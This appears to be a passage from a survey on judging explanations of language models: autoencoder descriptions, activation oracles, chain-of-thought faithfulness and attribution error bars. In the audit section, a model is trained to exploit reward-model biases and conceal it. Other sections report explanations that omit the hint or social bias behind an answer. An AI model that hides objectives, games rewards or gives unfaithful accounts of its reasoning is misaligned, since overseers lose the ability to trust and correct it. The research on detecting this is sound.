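If training for reconstruction made descriptions accurate, it should improve a tool that started out with bad ones. Denamganaï reports an experiment in which researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the example descriptions used in the first stage. One set was ordinary and the other made implausible claims. A language model then judged how many of the claims each autoencoder produced were plausible, given the text and general knowledge.

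| Example descriptions | Final explained variance | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilds activations almost as well as the first, with a difference of 0.02 in explained variance, but 99.3% of what it writes is implausible. The first makes about ten times as many plausible claims, which someone choosing between them by explained variance would not know. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less plausible than they had been after the first stage of training.

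Either mechanism Dingeto found could explain this. A few correct words about the subject may be enough for a good reconstruction, or the false claims may vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn to decode.

Nobody has established how accurate the plausibility judge was, and the experiment used a small model. Larger models may do better. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the share of unsupported claims was about 16 percentage points lower for the two largest models than for Qwen2.5-7B. But the experiment makes it hard to treat explained variance as evidence that a particular sentence is true.

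### Testing a claim by editing it

All these tests use the reconstructor to judge the text. A claim about what the model is planning can also be tested against the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet from the previous section, in which the model seems to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before it writes the second line. The tool's text for the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also included invented details such as the white jacket.

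The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at that position. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked roughly half the time.

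The added difference might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second test avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the tool's text and applied the resulting difference to the model. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. This behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

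These are better tests of a single claim than any reconstruction score, because the model's output can contradict the prediction. But the researchers calculate the difference from two pieces of text, so it would point from "rabbit" towards "mouse" even if the original activation had contained neither. A successful edit therefore shows that the words correspond to something the model can use at that position, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was true. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, though it worked on an older Claude model.

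### Finding a planted objective

Defenders of the tool can reply that it is right most often about themes, which are what auditors look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested its practical value on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. In an earlier project, researchers had trained this model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

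An AI agent then had to investigate the model and write a report, which counted as a success if it established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could only talk to the model and read the autoencoder's text sometimes succeeded. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools when the agent had no access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations during that answer and found references to known biases of reward models. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

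This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score because the planted objective provides ground truth about what the model has learned, and nothing in the prompt reveals that objective. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented documents either, though both of its parts started as copies of the model trained on them.

However, the autoencoder added nothing when agents could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the fictional study. Searching alone worked well there. The autoencoder did help agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly looked in the later parts, but it didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who happened to choose that layer would have missed the main clue.

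The success rate also describes whole investigations. An agent reads many descriptions, notices a recurring theme and tests it by questioning the model, so the investigation can succeed even if most of the individual claims are false. An auditor would need to know how often the tool produces mentions of reward models for a model without the planted objective before treating one such mention as evidence.

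Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide another argument that the tool's descriptions contain more than a summary of the prompt. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. They gave it either the document or the tool's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations while reading the document. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, the model guessed more accurately from the descriptions. The activations therefore contained information that the model could not readily report from the document, and the tool made some of it readable.

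Results were worse for claims about causes. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of their changes to the tool helped much. This may be because a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

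### Rewarding true claims

If the loss doesn't penalize false claims, the obvious remedy is to add a penalty. After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoder for another 50 with an additional reward based on a language model's score of each description from 1 to 9. The language model checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against four continuations that the studied model had written.

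The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially, and the tool kept most of its other abilities. The main side effect was that it became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the model's activations. This loss is worrying for an auditor because such a concept, like a suspicion the model hasn't stated, is in the activation but not in the text.

When the reward was added from the start of training, the tool learned to avoid errors by being vague. One document announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary tool wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The tool trained with the reward throughout described an academic event, "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative. Bazzani and Mossing therefore limit the reward to a short final phase.

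The extra reward applies only to claims that someone could check anyway. Under the judge's instructions, a claim about the model's inner state neither gains nor loses points. Training on checkable claims may also make uncheckable claims more accurate, if the tool becomes more careful overall, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Training that specifically improves the claims an auditor can check against the prompt also makes those claims a worse guide to the rest of the description. With an ordinary autoencoder, an auditor can use the error rate of the checkable claims as a rough estimate of the error rate of the others. After such training, the checkable claims are no longer a fair sample, and the estimate will probably be too optimistic.

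Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor's task instead of rewarding particular claims. The reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, the noisy copy might be consistent with either left or up. A description that rules out up and down then shows that the direction is left, so true information that previously earned no reward now earns one.

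With this change, the tool's descriptions were about as useful as before for predicting properties of the text. Unsupported claims were less common for all three models but still the majority, at 61% to 73%, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary autoencoders trained by the same team.

### Making the model easier to check

Dingeto changes the model under study rather than the interpretability tool. During training, small linear predictors read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count towards the model's own training loss, which keeps those facts readable. An auditor can then train a fresh probe for these facts and compare its readings with the claims in the text.

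In the artificial stories, a verbalizer for an ordinary model made 733 false claims about content that appeared before the activation was taken. A probe could confidently contradict only 27 of them. For a model with the extra training, the verbalizer made no false claims of this kind, and the probe could check every claim.

The results were weaker but still good for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had recently appeared. The probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a model without the extra training. It flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

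The probe also detected deliberate deception. Dingeto simulated someone who replaces a true word in a description with the false word that best preserves the reconstruction score. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur, so the score was almost useless for detecting it. The probe's AUROC was still 0.952, compared with 0.508 for the model without the extra training.

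For words outside the chosen 64, the probe did no better than it did on the ordinary model. The facts also became hard to read again within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. As with Steerling-8B, the model designed for feature attribution, the developer has to build this into the model before an audit. Nobody has tried this version on a large model.

A probe that confirms a claim shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the activation that held the chosen facts hardly affected the model's behaviour. Probing also requires someone to choose the facts in advance, but auditors turn to free text largely because they don't yet know what to look for.

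## Judging one piece of a model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so an auditor can read an explanation without a tool that describes activations. A single chain of thought, or trace, can help cause the answer because the model takes it as input when generating the rest of its output. But the answer may also depend on factors the trace leaves out.

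### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added remark such as "I think the answer is B". They keep the cases where the answer changes to match the hint and count how often the stated reasoning mentions the hint. This gives them partial ground truth, because they know one thing that influenced the answer.

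Turpin and colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 2023, and the early results were poor. In an example modelled on that study, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after they swapped the candidates' genders. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

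Some recent rates are much better, though they come from different tests. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) added to medical questions a sentence suggesting that colleagues or most doctors favoured a particular wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B gave that answer, its reasoning did not mention the suggestion in only 6% of cases. After training that made the model's reasoning much shorter, the figure was 40%.

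A mention can also be misleading. In 11% of such cases, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, presented the suggestion as agreeing with its own medical argument. The share rose to 37% after the same training. A reader would see the suggestion but have no reason to think it had decided the answer.

To see what these rates tell us about a single trace, suppose that an answer matches a hint and that there is a 50% chance the hint changed it. Suppose also that the model mentions hints that changed its answer with probability m, and never mentions other hints. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it changed the answer is

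(1 − m) / (2 − m).

If m is 0, as for gender in the nurse example, the probability stays at 50%, so we learn nothing from the silence. If m is 0.6, roughly the rate for Qwen3-8B after training for short reasoning, the probability falls to 29%. If m is 0.94, it falls to 6%.

A mention is stronger evidence, and under these assumptions it would prove that the hint changed the answer. In practice, a model may also mention hints that made no difference. If it mentions 60% of the hints that changed its answer and 20% of the hints that didn't, a mention raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

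Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore reassuring only if someone has measured a high value of m for the same model and the same kind of hint. The rate can change a lot depending on how the hint reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent retrieves emails. Among answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

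Every model stated this less often when the information came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). A rate measured with hints in the user's message could therefore badly mislead someone auditing an agent that reads email. The reasoning also did little to help a language model detect tailored answers. The stronger of two such monitors had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, and reading the reasoning as well as the conversation and answer added at most 0.02 of this.

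For a single trace, it can even be unclear whether the hint changed the answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and collected traces that then reached it without mentioning the hint. When they asked these problems again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Many of the changed answers may therefore have come from normal variation between runs. An auditor needs repeated runs with and without the hint before treating the hint as a cause.

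### Changing one concept at a time

Hint tests cover only influences that testers add to a question. Matton and colleagues test the influence of information already in the question. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as candidates' ages and genders, then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. They ask the model under study each version 50 times and compare the distributions of its answers.

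They measure the effect of a concept with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i in the original question and qᵢ its probability after the change, then

effect = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), averaged over the possible changes.

In the nurse example, the swap changed the probabilities for candidates A and B from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42.

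The explanations never cited gender, so gender's implied effect is 0. A question's score is the correlation between actual and implied effects. The table gives the average score for each of two sets of 30 questions, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
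| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

These models are now old, and the intervals are too wide to rank them, so the patterns behind the scores are more informative. Explanations from the two GPT models often left out the identity of the people in the question even when it affected the answer. Sometimes this hid a social bias. In other cases, identity information seemed to make the model refuse to choose between two people, but the explanation gave the question's ambiguity as the reason.

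Scores for single questions are even less precise. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. In each cell below, the first number is the concept's effect and the second is how often the explanations cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 100% | 0.03, cited 55% |
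| What they had signed up for | 0.04, cited 2% | 0.03, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, cited 2% | 0.64, cited 0% | 0.03, cited 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 (0.17 to 1.00) | −0.34 (−0.92 to 0.28) | 0.45 (−0.18 to 1.00) |

The three intervals overlap, so the data don't rule out equal scores. A correlation across only three concepts is weak evidence, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that also draws on data from the other questions. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls them towards the dataset's average. For GPT-4o, the ordinary correlation of the numbers in the table is −0.50, while the reported score is −0.34. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so the score of 0.45 depends on the other questions and on differences too small to show here. Such a score is therefore partly a dataset-level score. It also describes explanations from many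 runs, and the one an auditor is reading may differ from them.

The effect of a single concept is more useful. GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, yet removing this information had a large effect. The model went from almost always answering "undetermined" to often choosing the man who was asking for help. This is good evidence that explanations citing only ambiguity left out an important cause.

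*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests based on changing the input suit language models poorly, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts and even a missing comma can change the answer. Asking each version of the question 50 times deals with the first problem. To deal with the second, an auditor could also reword the question without changing any concept, and check that this affects the answers much less than changing a concept does.

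### What experts can tell from the text

These methods require running the model again, but an auditor may have only the transcript. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors can judge a single trace. It collected more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace and judged over 300 to be unfaithful. The experts attributed about 42% of these to reasoning constructed to justify an answer already chosen, and nearly all the rest to gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

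Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors with these labels, including one that guessed at random. Language models that read the trace usually did best. The strongest had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.79, depending on the subject and the model that wrote the trace, while random guessing scored between 0.10 and 0.47.

The experts probably could not know which traces were faithful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning, so the experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. According to the trace, the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and kept this meaning in English, so it did not originally stand for anything. The experts called this unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but any reversal is hard to find in the text. Even a trace that contradicts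 itself could be a faithful record of confused reasoning.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In one of the hint experiments by Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a coherent derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. An expert who saw only this text would have no reason to object to it.

The experts agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the scores Shen and colleagues report are from after the experts had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Even independent agreement would show that the labels are reliable but not that they are correct, because two readers can share a mistaken idea of what unfaithful reasoning looks like. A language model judge may share it too, especially since the judge prompt published with the benchmark describes the same signs the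 experts looked for.

Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than style. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's activations for wrong answers, and it separated traces labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful with an AUROC of 0.67. A classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. This support is modest, because the same probe did not clearly work for Qwen-2.5-7B. A high score on the benchmark is best read as agreement with careful readers, which is useful for deciding which traces to examine further.

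### Why wrong answers need separate scores

Angdembay and colleagues then examined what the detectors were picking up and found that the experts' labels depended heavily on whether the answer was correct.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |

About 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. Flagging every wrong answer predicts the faithfulness label with an AUROC of 0.696 on the 633 traces that had all the metrics being compared. No formula-based metric did better. This shows how much a detector can gain by recognising errors, although flagging wrong answers isn't a practical detector because it requires knowing the right answer.

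One standard metric removes each step of the reasoning in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes:

score = (1 / T) × Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to mean that the reasoning is faithful, because the answer depends on what the model wrote. Used this way, the metric had an AUROC of 0.349, so unfaithful traces usually scored higher than faithful ones.

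Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can work out a missing step again. For example, removing a step might lower the probability of its answer only from 0.95 to 0.90. If the model is justifying an answer it could not have reached by itself, the same removal might lower the probability to 0.50, so the faithful trace gets the worse score. Among traces with right answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones, which fits this account.

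The metric also did worse than chance on hinted traces, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the honest traces in that test came from problems the models could solve without help, so we would expect them to score low anyway. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is still indirect.

The metric may also measure a different claim from the one the experts judged. It tests whether the answer depends on each written step. If the model can replace a missing step, the correct result is that the answer doesn't depend on that step. Similarly, removing "wonderful" from the film review changed nothing because "superb" was still there. The score may help show whether the written steps were necessary, but it shouldn't be used to test whether the reasoning is honest.

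The next table gives AUROCs for all traces, then separately for traces with wrong and right answers. "Reversed" means the researchers treated high scores as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the metric worked better that way.

| Detector | All | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
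| Changes in the likely answer as steps are added, reversed | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Language model judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than chance, although the intervals do not rule out small effects. The judge still worked, but less well than on right answers. These detectors are therefore weakest when an auditor is investigating an error.

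This does not show in the pooled figures because many of the pairs that AUROC compares have one right answer and one wrong answer. Both answers are wrong in only 20% of the pairs, based on the label counts above (233/340 × 281/963). In 49% of the pairs, the unfaithful trace has a wrong answer and the faithful one has a right answer.

A detector that can only recognise wrong answers ranks those 49% of pairs correctly and the reverse case, 9% of pairs, incorrectly. In the other 42%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so it ranks them at chance. Its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.42 / 2, or 0.70, although it can't distinguish a faithful error from an unfaithful one.

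The judge does better than this, but its scores also partly track errors, predicting whether an answer is wrong with an AUROC of 0.684. Its 0.679 on wrong answers pools traces from four models, and differences between the models inflate the combined figure, as in Simpson's paradox. For each model separately, the figure was between 0.60 and 0.66. These lower figures are the relevant ones for an auditor, who usually deals with one model at a time.

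The judge was GPT-4o-mini with one fixed prompt, and a stronger model might do better. The 69% is also uncertain, because it would be 52% under the counts in the original paper, which used an earlier set of labels. The experts could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced their judgement.

### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation could be useful even if nobody can check it against the model's actual reasoning. If a model says it denied a loan because of late payments, a reader can predict how it would treat a similar applicant who always paid on time. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging explanations by whether they help people make such predictions correctly.

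Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the similar cases were real records that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

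gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the comparison with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues also describe its results as positive.

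This is evidence that stated reasons carry information about how models decide. But most of the gain doesn't require the model to have special information about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. The consistent drop suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

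The average also includes misleading explanations. For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking action. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered into the men. Mayne and colleagues say their score describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

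Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when the model's answer differed between the original case and the similar one, reading the reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than they were without it. In one example, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. Olmo3-7B's reasoning for the first patient played down genetic risk and named glucose as the main factor, so all three predictors expected the same answer for the second patient, but the model gave the opposite answer. This weakness matters to rejected applicants and auditors, who often want to know what would change an answer.

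Someone who can run the model can test a single explanation by using it to predict the result of a specific experiment, instead of relying on an average. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function while explaining a short program. The investigator proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with these names, but in only one of 30 after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

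This test gives much stronger evidence about one explanation than any of the scores above, and a full investigation costs only one or two dollars. The test would also work on an explanation that the model gives for its own behavior. Predicting the test's result without running it is harder. A language model that read the transcript predicted the result no better when it could also use tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders.

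Even when an edit changes a model's behaviour as an explanation predicts, the change may have other causes. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and that an edit can change several things at once. Some behaviour, such as the name a model picks for a character in a story, is also so unstable that almost any rewording affects it. Before accepting an explanation, an auditor should therefore also try edits that it predicts will make no difference.

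## Attaching a confidence or a guarantee to one explanation

Testing explanations by experiment takes new work for each one, and some claims about a model's internal state lead to no prediction that an experiment could check. Some methods therefore attach a confidence score, a margin of error or a mathematical proof to each explanation. These can be correct and still apply to a narrower claim than the reader has in mind.

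### Confidence in an oracle's answer

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. At each placeholder, the software takes the oracle's own activation h and adds the activation v under study, rescaled to the same length:

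h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so an oracle can only get it from the activations. The oracle named the word in 21% of tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is a clear improvement, but about four answers in five were still wrong, and the text of an answer doesn't show whether it is right.

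*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the same game to test whether a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and the method.

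They measured AUROC, with right answers as the positive cases, and the expected calibration error. To compute the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The table gives the range of each measure across the four oracles.

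| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Asking 20 times and taking the share of the most common answer | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| The probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| The probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
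| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

Scoring the listed candidates separated right from wrong answers best on every oracle, although another method always had a lower calibration error. Scoring also raised accuracy to 53–65%, from 22–43% with free-form answers. Nearly all the wrong free-form answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". In about a third to a half of those cases, scoring the candidates found the right word. On every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers chosen by scoring were right.

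When the oracle has to answer in free text, agreement across twenty answers is the safest confidence measure, because its worst calibration error was lower than that of any other free-text method. The confidence number an oracle writes is useless, since one oracle wrote "100" almost every time and another gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. In one example with the word "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

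The calibration error is also a dataset-level score. An oracle that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence has a calibration error of 0. With agreement over twenty answers, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 40% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when the word was "moon" and 12% when it was "rock". A constant 40% would be far too low for "moon" and far too high for "rock", and an auditor who doesn't know the word can't tell whether the reported confidence is too low or too high.

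It is doubtful that calibration on secret words carries over to a real audit. Torrielli and colleagues rescaled the scores using labelled answers and then tested them on other answers. For the probability of the written word on Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.018 when both sets of answers involved the same secret words, but 0.128 when they fitted the rescaling on ten words and tested it on the other ten. For agreement on the same oracle, rescaling raised the error on new words from 0.061 to 0.094. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle showed no such loss. But these tests only moved from one word to another within the same game, and a hidden objective differs from a secret word in many more ways than two secret words differ from each other.

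Scoring candidates is also a problem in an audit because the auditor has to list the possible answers, and the probabilities always add up to 1 over that list. If the true objective isn't on the list, a wrong one may still get a high confidence. Torrielli and colleagues consider the case with no candidates and no labelled examples the most important one for auditing. There they suggest using the scores only to decide which answers to check by hand first. This is sensible because it requires only that right answers tend to score higher, not that answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

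### Error bars on an attribution

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP explain an output by running the model on random alterations of the input and fitting a linear formula to the results. Another random sample gives a somewhat different attribution. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure this uncertainty by treating the attribution as a statistical estimate:

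f(z) = φ·z + ε.

Here z records which features are present in an altered input, φ contains the attributions, and ε is the difference between the formula and the model. The Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, return a 95% interval for each attribution.

For one defendant in a dataset on reoffending, LIME's attributions from 100 altered inputs contradicted those from 2,000. The intervals from the 100 overlapped, a sign that the features should not be ranked. With 2,000, it was clear which feature mattered most. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many altered inputs, and the number needed also varies from case to case. In one test on handwritten digits, the narrower intervals took about 200 altered inputs for some images and up to 20,000 for others.

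Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 altered inputs and checking whether they contained the attributions computed from 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset or image class, and BayesSHAP's did so 87.9% to 98.4% of the time. The intervals therefore describe the sampling error fairly well. But the same method produced both sets of attributions, so the test doesn't measure whether they describe the model correctly.

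The film review from earlier shows how a narrow interval can surround the wrong number. The model's score was 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c, where a, b and c stand for "wonderful", "superb" and "recommend". If all eight combinations of the three words count equally, the best linear formula is

0.15 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.4c.

With enough samples, the interval for "wonderful" narrows around 0.3, the word's average effect over versions of the review with and without "superb". But removing "wonderful" from the actual review changes nothing, and its effect without "superb" is 0.6. The narrow interval excludes both of these values, so it is wrong for someone who wants to know either effect.

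The linear formula is also off by 0.15 for every combination of words, and more samples cannot reduce this. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, as the number of samples grows, the intervals for the attributions shrink to zero width, while the error term converges to the linear formula's misfit. Their method reports this misfit separately, and an auditor should read it alongside the intervals. But a good fit is evidence only about the model's behavior on the altered inputs. Slack and colleagues warn that a model built to behave differently on artificial inputs could probably fool the Bayesian versions too.

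### Recomputing doubtful attributions

An explanation method can also set aside the cases where it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) does this for quick approximations of SHAP. Exact SHAP values require 2ᵈ runs of the model for d features, which is 4,096 runs for 12 features and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 58. An amortized explainer is a separate model that avoids this computation by learning to predict the attributions directly, but some of its predictions are poor. For a negative restaurant review, one such explainer missed the words "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than".

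The researchers estimate the error of each quick explanation either by training up to 20 explainers from different random starts and measuring how much their attributions vary, or by training another model to predict the error. Explanations with a low estimated error go straight to the user. For the rest, the system runs a slower sampling method and takes a weighted average of the slow and quick attributions. The weights come from earlier cases with a similar estimated error.

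The table gives approximate mean squared errors, measured against a much more expensive computation of the same attributions.

| Dataset | All quick explanations | Half with the lowest estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The selection works well on two datasets and helps only a little on news sharing. Its guarantee covers the average error of the explanations that pass, so an individual one can still be poor. That error is only the distance from the result of a compute-intensive SHAP calculation. For the film review, an explanation with a perfect score would give "wonderful" 0.3, a number that has its own limits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have therefore reduced the compute needed to estimate SHAP values, but an auditor still has to decide whether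 SHAP measures the right thing.

### A rule that holds for most altered inputs

Anchors, the rule-based method from earlier, gives a guarantee about a single input. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of the method, defines a rule's precision as the share of altered inputs fitting the rule that get the same output as the original. In the usual form, the method looks for a rule that satisfies

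P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The threshold τ is often 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk that sampling error makes the search return a wrong result. This precision is the same quantity as Dasgupta and colleagues' local sufficiency, so it scores one explanation.

Suppose 98% of the sampled inputs fitting a rule keep the original output. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,660 samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's true precision is at least 95%. This sample size applies to one rule chosen in advance, and a search through many rules needs more samples.

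A rule that passes can still fail for one altered input in 20. The guarantee also depends on how the method alters the input. *GANchors* (2019) argues that the original method's altered images aren't representative of the images the model was trained for, so high precision on them may be weak evidence about real photographs.

The guarantee also doesn't single out one rule. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method should return the qualifying rule that covers the most inputs. But *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that when the prediction is easy and several rules qualify, the official code picks one at random. Two auditors could therefore get different explanations of the same output, both with a valid guarantee.

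### A proof for every allowed change

Logic-based methods replace "most altered inputs" with "all of them". Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use the following definition. Take a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

f(x_S ; x̃_rest) = f(x) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

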